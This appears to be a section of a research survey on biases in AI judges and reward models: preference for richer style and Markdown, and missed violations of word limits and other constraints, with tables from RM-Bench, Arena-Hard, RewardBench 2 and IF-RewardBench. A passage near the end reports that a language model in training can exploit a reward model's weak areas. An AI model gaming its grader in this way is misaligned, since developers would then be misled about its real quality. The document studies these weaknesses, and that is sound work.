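A grader that couldn't recognise the errors and had no preference between styles would score 50% on both normal and hard pairs. A score well below 50% on the hard pairs therefore requires a preference for the richer style. A grader that had this preference but couldn't recognise the errors would score about 50% on normal pairs and close to zero on hard ones. The reward models' scores match neither pattern.

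A rough calculation gives a minimum for how often style outweighs an error that a reward model can recognise. INF-ORM was right on 77.5% of normal pairs, where the two answers have matching styles. If it recognises the error in some pairs and guesses in the rest, it must recognise the error in 55% of them, because guessing right on half of the remaining 45% supplies the other 22.5 points. If style never overrode a recognised error, INF-ORM would score at least 55% on the hard pairs, even if it got all the others wrong. It scored 25.1%. So in at least 30% of pairs, it recognised the error when the styles matched but preferred the wrong answer when that answer had the richer style. Across the six reward models in the table, this minimum share ranges from 19% to 30%.

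In these cases, style either outweighed the error or kept the grader from noticing it, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The same grader finds the error when style is equal, so it isn't simply unable to detect it. DeepSeek-R1's drop from 83.7% to 50.1% shows that it isn't indifferent to style either.

The answers in these pairs differ in content as well as style. A concise chat answer averages 40 tokens, while a detailed wrong one averages 406. The longer answer probably contains a good deal of true and useful information besides its one error, so a reader might reasonably prefer it, though someone who asked for a fact would rather have the short correct answer. *RM-Bench* counts a preference for the longer answer as a mistake in every case. The wrong detailed answers are also about 16% longer than the right ones, so even the normal pairs don't hold length quite constant.

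### Reading the hard score alongside the easy one

A grader can also do well on hard pairs by marking down richly styled answers. In the original RM-Bench results, the reward model SteerLM-70B scored 69% on hard chat pairs, 60% on normal ones and only 41% on easy ones. On the hard score alone, it would have ranked above most of the other models.

Methods that remove a bias can push a reward model in this direction. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods consistently raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs and lowered it on the easy ones. Its own method, which adjusts individual neurons in the reward model, did not lower accuracy on the easy pairs, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the hard pairs for one tested model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for list structure also overcorrected, pushing reward models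 past what people preferred.

Some evidence suggests that the hard score matters for training. RM-Bench compared four language models that earlier work had trained against four different reward models. The higher a reward model's hard score on chat, the less the language model trained against it relied on length and formatting to do well on a separate chat benchmark. Four models can only suggest a trend, and all four started from the same base model.

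The table's scores may also make current judges look worse than they are. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two RM-Bench scores for each of several recent judges, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For seven of them, the lower score is between 62.6% and 83.6% and the higher between 95.5% and 99.7%. But these are overall scores, so they don't separately measure how well a judge does when the wrong answer has the richer style.

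## How much weight AI judges give to style when a rubric lists other criteria

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. They had judges mark each answer on several named criteria as well as give an overall verdict, so they could see which marks the verdict followed. In LLMBar and RM-Bench, the judge only picks the better answer, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its errors.

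### Five marks and a verdict

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and chooses one of five verdicts from "much better" to "much worse". The benchmark converts each model's verdicts into a single score that estimates how often the model beats the baseline.

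The researchers rewrote the prompt to make the judge compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The prompt didn't rank the five criteria, and it told the judge not to favour longer answers. The researchers scored a range of models this way, many of them fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and correlated each criterion's scores with the overall scores. The table gives the average for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

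| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that judges give the criteria very different weights. None of the figures measures the weight given to hard constraints alone, because the prompt groups following instructions with factual accuracy and spelling under correctness. A judge that caught every false claim but ignored every word limit could still have a high correlation for correctness.

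### Why a high correlation is not a weight

A judge's style marks can correlate perfectly with its overall scores even when style has no weight in them. Suppose three models get 2, 3 and 4 for correctness, and the judge copies those marks as its overall scores. If the more accurate models also write better, their style marks might be 2, 3 and 4 as well.

When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, they found that its marks for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly, and about equally, on one underlying factor. The correlations therefore can't show which of the three criteria the judge was using.

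The style mark also probably did not measure style as the prompt defined it. The prompt asked for varied, creative writing and warned against long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. In a published example, the top-scoring model begins "What a fantastic idea!", gives one list after another and ends by wishing the user luck. Since style and overall scores matched almost perfectly, this model must have scored very well on style too. The judge's general impression may have influenced the style mark through a halo effect.

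The correlations also compare whole models, so they don't show how the judge decides between two answers. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used the five marks to predict the verdict in each individual comparison. The marks left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with its reasoning turned off. After conversion to model-level scores, the marks explained 99.8% of the variation. Combining hundreds of verdicts probably averages out the peculiarities of each question and leaves the general differences between models, which most of the criteria reflect. A correlation of 0.999 between models is therefore weak evidence about any single verdict.

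Researchers can also study a criterion's weight by changing the judge's instructions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions twice, first with Arena-Hard's usual criteria and then with criteria that put accuracy first. The overall score moved by only half a point. The outcome changed on 26.9% of questions, but it also changed on 21.2% when Yorke reran the original prompt. So the new priority made little difference, perhaps because the judge already put accuracy first on such questions, or because it couldn't find any more errors.

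### Altering one property of an answer

A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues avoids the problem that good answers tend to be well written, because it compares each answer with an altered version of itself. They made four altered sets of the top-scoring model's answers. In one, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand. For the other three, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to be repetitive, very short or sarcastic, with instructions to keep the factual claims. GPT-4o mini was also the judge.

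| Alteration | Loss of overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Shortened | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

A model that started with a score of 50 would fall to 43.5 if its answers contained wrong facts and to 2 if they were sarcastic, so tone clearly affects the verdict.

The losses still don't measure how heavily the judge weighs tone against accuracy, because the alterations differ so much in size. In the published example, the factual error is a single bullet point recommending inconsistent data formatting in a long plan for building a chatbot. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, and the judge's prompt had asked for a friendly tone. Many people might also prefer the answer with one bad bullet point, but the researchers didn't have people compare the altered answers. The 63% loss is ambiguous too, since shortening an answer can remove useful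 explanation.

Feuer and colleagues report how much wrong facts lowered the overall score, but not how they changed the correctness mark, so the small drop doesn't show whether the judge detected the errors.

Later work suggests that judges miss many small changes of substance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They set the threshold for each verdict so that the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless rewordings. With that setting, the judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change them. Counting words is a different task, but a judge could likewise miss that an answer exceeds a word limit, even if style doesn't sway it.

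### Judge scores and ground truth

If judges reward style over substance, a model could rise in their rankings without getting better at following instructions. To check this, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, safety and instruction following, with more than 150,000 questions. Every question has a known answer, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preference. The instruction-following part has 740 items, 540 of them from IFEval, which makes it the part of the study closest to testing hard constraints.

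The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three datasets and compared each version before and after preference training with DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | Instruction following | World knowledge | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's ranking of these six models is nearly the reverse of their ranking on instruction following. The judge ranked the Magpie model with DPO first and the Tulu model without DPO last, but on instruction following they came fifth and second. A high judge score can therefore go with comparatively poor instruction following, though six closely related models can't establish a general rule.

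DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's judge score, while its instruction-following score rose by only 1.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3.5. A developer who saw only the judge's score could easily have concluded that the model had become much better at following instructions. The results don't show that preference training taught the models to break constraints, since none of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from chance. The models may also have improved in ways that matter for Arena-Hard's questions but that IFEval doesn't test.

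Feuer and colleagues also compared public rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, whose questions mostly have known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. The human votes correlated with LiveBench and HELM at only 0.65 and 0.68, so some of the AI judges' disagreement with those two benchmarks may reflect preferences that people share.

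Arena-Hard has changed since then. Its documentation now recommends a different judge, Gemini 2.5, with a statistical adjustment for style, as Yorke notes.

### The same content in Markdown and in prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) isolated the effect of formatting by presenting the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with features such as headings and lists. Five judges compared the two versions for 50 questions, in both orders, and could declare a tie. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose which version they would rather read and use. The preference score in the table is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose.

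| Judge | Preference score, all pairs | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Human annotators | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown more often than the people did. The human figure is rough, because one of the two annotators was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, and Llama's figure falls only just outside it. The judges' preference for Markdown was strongest for technical questions, where headings and lists may help readers, and weakest for creative writing.

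Because the paired answers have the same content, better substance can't explain the preference for Markdown. But the experiment doesn't measure how much weight formatting has against other criteria, because the answers differ only in formatting. A judge that added one point for Markdown and subtracted ten for breaking a word limit would choose the Markdown answer in every one of these pairs, but it would still prefer a plain answer that met the limit to a Markdown answer that broke it. RM-Bench's hard pairs are more informative about weight because the more polished answer contains a factual error.

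Soumik also tested ways to correct the judges. Having them reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced their preference for Markdown most, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging each pair twice with the order swapped barely changed it. Combining step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and swapped order raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on a general benchmark from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73.

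Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard format. Either could lead to wrong judgments when the format is itself a hard constraint. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, converting the answer to prose removes the evidence of whether the model complied.

The evidence on length is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was 0.001. But when Soumik had a model pad answers without adding new facts, the same Llama model strongly preferred the padded versions, with a preference score of +0.44. Both results could be right if the longer answers in Norman and colleagues' pairs tended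 to have other faults that offset its preference for length.

### Plain strong ideas against polished weak ones

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied both style and substance. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, takes 600 research ideas from published papers and presents each in 15 versions. Some change only the style, for example by sounding more visionary or confident, while others remove the supporting substance or introduce a logical flaw. Human annotators judged that about 93% of sampled style-only rewrites preserved the scientific substance.

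Four general-purpose judges scored the versions one at a time. Style-only changes shifted their scores, but the judges also had trouble recognising substance. In the pairs meant to test this, they gave the stronger idea a higher score only 50.4% of the time. Ties count as failures, so 50% isn't the level of chance. When the stronger idea was in plain language and the weaker one was packaged persuasively, the figure was 55.4%. If style routinely overrode substance, this second figure should be the lower one. The pairs aren't closely matched, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the failures came from not recognising the better idea.

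The judges also differed widely. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the plain, strong idea above the polished, weak one in 94% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 1%. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style raised the average only from 55.4% to 57.1%. Ji and colleagues then trained a small model to identify each idea's style and generate instructions for the judge on what to disregard, which raised the average to 89.9%.

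## Reward models choosing between answers that keep or break a constraint

A grader can find a missing keyword or an overlong answer by searching or counting, without the knowledge needed to spot a false fact or a weak research idea. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether graders notice errors like these when the same model wrote all the answers to a prompt. The earlier one, by Peng and colleagues, has 444 pairs of answers.

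### Pairs sorted by the number of broken constraints

Peng and colleagues took short requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o add three to five constraints to each. GPT-4o then wrote eight answers to each request, and the researchers paired one that met all the constraints with one that broke at least one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the compliant answer, grouped by how many constraints the other answer broke.

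| Grader | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 74.5 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 74.5 | 61.7 | 55.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
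| **General models** | | | |
| o3-mini | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |

All the graders did worst when the rejected answer broke only one constraint. The reward models scored between 54% and 60% in that group, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the scores of INF-ORM, the smaller internlm2 model and GPT-4o, which had written all the answers, could be due to guessing. The group with three or more broken constraints is small, with margins of 10 to 13 points, so differences between graders there mean little.

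ArmoRM's accuracy fits a simple model in which it detects any given violation 19% of the time, chooses the compliant answer whenever it detects one, and otherwise picks at random. The predicted accuracy is 59.5% on pairs with one broken constraint, 67% with two and 73% with three, very close to the actual results. But the same pattern could arise if ArmoRM detected every violation and subtracted a little for each, since small deductions add up in the same way as small chances of detection.

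The model's predictions fit the other reward models less well. Skywork-Gemma's 56.1% implies that it detects 12% of violations. At that rate, it would score at most 74% even if every rejected answer broke five constraints, but it scored 87.2% on the pairs with three or more. Answers that break several constraints may also be worse in other ways, for instance because they are based on a misreading of the request. If so, some of the rise comes from general quality rather than from the constraints.

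The pairs also mix hard constraints with soft ones, such as humour or an empathetic tone. The paper says only that "automated verification" identified the compliant answers, and a short program can't verify humour. Some labels may therefore be wrong, which would lower every grader's score. But many of the single violations must be real and detectable, because RewardAgent, a system from the same paper that writes code to check constraints, chose correctly in 78.0% of those pairs.

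The same six reward models did better on RM-Bench's style-matched pairs than on the pairs with one broken constraint, but this doesn't mean they give more weight to facts than to constraints. RM-Bench's wrong answers are edited copies of the right ones, so little besides the factual error can affect the choice. GPT-4o wrote each answer in the constraint pairs separately, so the two also differ in wording, length and content. Those differences can easily outweigh a small deduction for one broken constraint, even if they favour the compliant answer as often as the non-compliant one. Peng and colleagues don't report checking that the two answers were otherwise equally good.

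### One compliant answer among four

Malik and colleagues used a verifier to check the answers in RewardBench 2's section on precise instruction following. The section has 160 prompts, most of them real users' questions to a chatbot with a constraint from IFBench's list added at the end. Each prompt comes with four answers, one that satisfies the constraint and three that break it. A grader gets the item right if it ranks the compliant answer first, so random guessing scores 25%.

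In one item, a user asks for the root meaning of politics and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers trace the word to the Greek *politikos* and open with almost the same sentence. The compliant answer puts an emoji after each sentence. Another explains the word's origin just as clearly but puts three emojis after its last sentence instead of one after each. A reader who had forgotten the emoji request would have little reason to prefer one of these two answers over the other.

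The researchers deliberately kept the four answers similar because, they point out, nobody can say in general whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. They took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. This also prevents a reward model from favouring answers by the model it was built from, a slight bias they had measured. They dropped the constraints that damaged the writing most, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked every item by hand to make sure that compliance hadn't lowered the answer's quality.

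The table shows how some of the best graders on RewardBench 2 scored, in percent, on three of its sections. The safety section tests whether a grader chooses the right response, usually a refusal, to a potentially harmful request. The focus section tests whether it chooses an answer to the user's question over answers to slightly different questions.

| Grader | Precise instruction following | Safety | Focus |
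|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 35.0 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

Of the 21 leading graders that Malik and colleagues list, 13 scored between 35% and 47% on precise instruction following, and 16 scored above 90% on both safety and focus. All three sections use four answers per prompt, so the low scores don't come from having more answers to choose from. If a grader either recognises the compliant answer or guesses, a score of 41.9% means it recognises the answer in about 23% of items, and the best score, 66.3%, means it does so in 55%.

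These results show that graders are insensitive to violations, but not that graders favour polish. Three of the four answers break the constraint, and compliance doesn't affect writing quality, so a grader that ignored the constraint and always picked the best-written answer would score about 25%, the same as one that guessed. A preference for polish would push the score below 25% only if the non-compliant answers were usually better written, which the researchers took care to prevent. A low score also doesn't show whether a grader missed the violation or gave it so little weight that slightly better writing outweighed it.

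### What larger models and other training data change

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. They report the best result for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. All 18 results for precise instruction following are between 31.9% and 45.0%. A reward model built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 41.9%, while one built from the 8-billion-parameter version with the same data scored 44.4%.

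Changing the preference data had a large effect on focus but little on following constraints. With one starting model, switching to a different set of preference pairs raised the focus score from 71.3% to 93.7%, but the score for precise instruction following only from 35.6% to 37.5%. One likely reason is that few ordinary preference pairs differ mainly in whether an answer obeys a word limit or puts emojis in the right places, so the raters' choices contain little information about such constraints.

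But small reward models can do better. The first version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 42.5%, and the second, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 66.3%. The developers evidently changed something that matters, but we can't tell what from the scores alone.

### Newer judges in 2026

The most recent general models scored on these prompts include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores date from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

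Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, with the models' reasoning turned off. The benchmark's standard prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but not constraints. In one test, they added an instruction to focus on whether the answer satisfies every explicit constraint. Separately, they averaged eight ratings of each answer. The table gives the percentage of items each judge got right.

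| Judge | One rating | One rating, constraint sentence | Eight ratings | Eight ratings, constraint sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.1 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 64.4 | 68.1 |

The results suggest that GPT-5.4 often misses violations when it can't reason at length. If it had noticed them and merely thought them unimportant, the added sentence should have helped a great deal. But the sentence didn't help with one rating, and with eight ratings it added about four points, well within the margin of error of about eight points. The evidence is less clear for Sonnet, which gained six or seven points. The judges also may not have treated the sentence as the top priority, because it came at the end of a list that still included creativity and detail.

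Lail and Markham counted an item as wrong if the compliant answer tied for first place, which makes the single-rating scores look worse than the judges' preferences are. Malik and colleagues gave partial credit for ties, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Across the whole benchmark, averaging eight ratings cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of items to 4.5%, so some of the gain from averaging comes from separating answers that had received the same whole-number rating.

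Better instructions helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash much more. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model study 100 of the items with their correct answers, write several sets of judging instructions and refine them. They kept the set that worked best and tested it on the other 60 items. DeepSeek's score rose from 45.0% to 76.1%, so with its original prompt it had failed to catch violations it could find. As with the rules that helped GPT-4 on LLMBar, the instructions may have changed what DeepSeek looked for or how much weight it gave to what it found.

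That 76.1% may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The instructions came from items designed like the test items, in which a constraint always decides the right answer. A judge that learns to look only for the constraint will do well on these items but could do badly where other qualities matter. The same method raised Qwen3-8B only from 30.0% to 42.8%, and Yue and colleagues observed that weaker models may not follow such instructions reliably.

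Small judges may not benefit from a tool that could count words. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), letting Qwen3 judges run code changed their scores by less than one percent or lowered them. The judges improved substantially only after reinforcement learning taught them to use code. The tests covered judging in general, not just constraints.

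Training can also make a judge better at one task and worse at another. *VERA* reports that its method improved 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges on every RewardBench 2 section it compared except safety, where the smaller judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 50%.

### Do these scores predict the results of training?

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues looked for measures of a reward model that predict how well a language model will perform after training against it. For one measure, language models write many answers to each IFEval prompt, and IFEval's verifiers label each answer correct or incorrect. The score is how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The best reward model, internLM2-7B-Reward, scored 64%, just 12 points above the 52% scored by a baseline that used length alone.

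The researchers then used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers for 8,000 prompts, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO. People compared the resulting models on Chatbot Arena in 12,190 blind votes. Across the nine reward models, the correlation between the published IFEval scores and the Arena scores works out at about 0.16. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the second-best IFEval score, 63%, but the model trained on its choices got the lowest Arena score. Athene-RM-8B scored 57% on IFEval, and the model trained on its choices came second in the votes.

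A reward model's failure to detect broken constraints may still matter. The votes measure which answers people like, and voters may overlook broken constraints or ask questions that contain none. Training with such a reward model could therefore produce a popular language model that often ignores word limits. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's worst result across categories of human-preference prompts, such as coding or mathematics, predicted the votes better than its average did. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training. If so, poor detection of violations would matter most when the training prompts contain many constraints.

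Malik and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between benchmark scores and training results when they trained a language model against each of 17 reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Nine of the reward models shared the language model's origins and had trained on similar prompts. Their overall benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69, but the language models trained against them all averaged about 60 on a set of general tests. Three reward models built from a different model scored higher on the benchmark, between 69 and 73, but the language models trained against them averaged only 55 to 56. A developer therefore can't simply pick the reward model with the best benchmark score. Very low scores did predict poor results, since a reward model that scored 6 lowered the language model's average from 54 to 38.

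## AI judges asked about one requirement at a time

An AI judge asked only whether an answer meets one requirement doesn't have to weigh that requirement against anything else. If it still marks an unmet requirement as met, it has overlooked the violation, misread the requirement, or let the answer's general quality affect its verdict.

Wen and colleagues asked 14 general models whether answers met individual constraints. Their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers by 16 language models. Some instructions run over several turns of conversation, and others include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over the user's. Where the source benchmark supplied checking scripts, the researchers used them to label the answers. For the rest, two people judged each answer against every constraint,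 and another person reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the other answers. The answers met 74.6% of their constraints.

### Ranking answers that break different constraints

In an example from Wen and colleagues, the user asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. The table shows whether each of four answers meets these constraints.

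| Answer | Meaningful | At least 8 words | At most 10 letters | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street." | yes | yes (8) | yes (8) | yes |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." | yes | yes (8) | no (13) | yes |
| "She sees bees at the tree." | yes | no (6) | yes (7) | no |
| "The brown fox is runing." (sic) | yes | no (5) | no (14) | no |

The sentence about trees is clearly the best and the one about the fox clearly the worst. The cat sentence meets three constraints and the bees sentence two, so a simple count would rank the cat sentence higher. But of the two, only the bees sentence keeps to the letter limit, which a user might care about most. Wen and colleagues therefore leave this pair unranked. In their *preference graph*, one answer beats another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. This rule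 ranks the other five pairs.

Annotators also removed pairs in which the two answers differed noticeably in style, formatting or writing quality, or in which the less compliant answer was better written. They kept 71.2% of the pairs whose answers the rule had ranked, leaving 9,145 pairs across the benchmark. The more compliant answers in these pairs average 1,276 characters and the less compliant ones 1,248. A preference for long or polished answers therefore can't explain much of a judge's failure to rank them correctly.

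To score a ranking, the researchers use *Kendall's tau*. In its simplest form, this is the number of pairs the judge ordered correctly minus the number it reversed, divided by the total number of pairs that the graph puts in order. A judge that ordered four of the five pairs above correctly and reversed the fifth would score (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. Wen and colleagues use a variant that also adjusts for ties.

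### A judge that always answers "met"

The table gives results for some of the judges and for people who hadn't worked on the labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The last two columns give Kendall's tau. With a checklist, the judge marks whether each constraint is met, and the share it marks as met determines its ranking. Without one, it compares the answers in pairs.

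| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, broken constraints | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
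| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

All the judges score well in the first column, but a judge that always answered "met" without reading anything would do about as well as the weaker ones. Its recall of met constraints would be 100% and its precision 74.6%, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.746 / (0.746 + 1), or about 0.85. Its F1 on broken constraints would be 0, and it couldn't rank answers because it would give them all the same score. The comparison is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each example and then average, which would probably put this judge slightly below 0.85.

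Recall of violations matters more for training, and one can estimate it from the two F1 scores by treating them as if they covered all the constraints at once. By this estimate, people caught about 68% of the violations, Gemini-3-Pro about 60% and Qwen-3-32B about 24%. These figures are rough, again because of the averaging, but they show that a score of 0.853 can go with many missed violations.

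People themselves reach an F1 of only 0.744, so some of these labels are debatable, and a judge can't reasonably be expected to reach 1. The original annotators agreed on 92% of their judgments before any discussion, but much of that agreement comes from the many constraints that were plainly met. On broken constraints, Gemini-3-Pro scores only slightly below people, while Qwen-3-32B gets less than half the human score.

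*MCJudgeBench* shows the same weakness with newer judges. Its annotators marked 555 of 653 constraints as met and the rest as partly met or broken, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 80.9% of the time even with reasoning turned on. The judges were best at recognising met constraints and worst at recognising partly met ones, which they marked as met more often than as partly met.

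*SEQUOR* found the opposite, with all its judges detecting violations more easily than they confirmed compliance. This is probably because its non-compliant answers came from models asked to break the constraint. A model told to ignore a 50-word limit may write 200 words, which is easier to detect than the 53 words a model may write when trying to obey. IF-RewardBench and *MCJudgeBench* use answers from models that were trying to comply, as do most training runs.

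### How much a checklist helps

The judges in the table ranked answers better with a checklist than without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that without one, judges have trouble picking out the constraints in a complex instruction. But the averages combine three kinds of instruction, and on single-turn requests the stronger judges gained little or nothing. With the checklist, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.589 to 0.561 and GPT-5-mini barely changed, from 0.521 to 0.523, while Qwen-3-32B rose from 0.189 to 0.244. The prompt for comparing pairs already told the judge to put instruction-following first, so strong judges may not have needed a checklist.

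The checklist helped much more when the constraints came from earlier turns or a system prompt. Some of that gain came from settling which instructions took priority, rather than from catching overlooked violations. Fifty of the instructions come from a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often conflict, and GLM-4.6's tau on them was −0.568, far worse than chance. In one case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. In its explanation, GLM-4.6 noted that one answer obeyed the system prompt but preferred the other for following the user's latest request. A checklist prevents this mistake by listing only the system prompt's constraints.

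Dedicated reward models can't use a checklist in this way. Of the eight that Wen and colleagues tested, the best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which also did well on RewardBench 2's constraint section. Its tau of 0.133 means it put roughly 57% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the pairs were matched for style, the low scores again look like insensitivity to violations rather than a preference for polish.

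### Which requirements judges get wrong

In IF-RewardBench, judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or on staying in a given role or situation. Wen and colleagues compared the constraint types using a correlation measure that allows for differences in how often answers comply. The gap between judges and people was also widest for style and situation. These results suggest that judges don't miss violations mainly because they can't count, since numerical and format constraints would then be the most difficult to judge. Missed violations are therefore not limited to hard constraints, although those are the ones for which a simpler alternative to an AI judge often exists.

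Wen and colleagues point out that code can't reliably check some requirements that sound precise. To verify "generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", a program must first work out which parts of the answer are titles. A request to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling combines a formatting rule with a judgement about meaning. A language model could extract the relevant parts for code to count, but extraction errors would carry over into the result.

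Judges also did worse when an instruction had many constraints or when a stronger model had written the answers. Wen and colleagues think stronger models' answers are harder to judge because they are better and more alike. If so, judging becomes harder as the model in training improves.

More computation helps some judges more than others. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its checklist ranking score from 0.422 to 0.284, while a majority vote over five runs raised it to 0.484. Qwen-3-32B changed much less, falling to 0.253 without reasoning and rising to 0.296 with five votes. Voting corrects mistakes that a judge makes in only some runs, so Qwen's small gain suggests that it repeats most of its mistakes from run to run.

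The researchers also had judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. Gemini-3-Flash, comparing answers without a checklist, picked answers that met 85.4% of their constraints on average. Llama-3.1-8B, whose rankings on the benchmark were no better than chance, picked answers that met 79.6%. The gap was only about six percentage points, partly because most of the answers already met most of their constraints.

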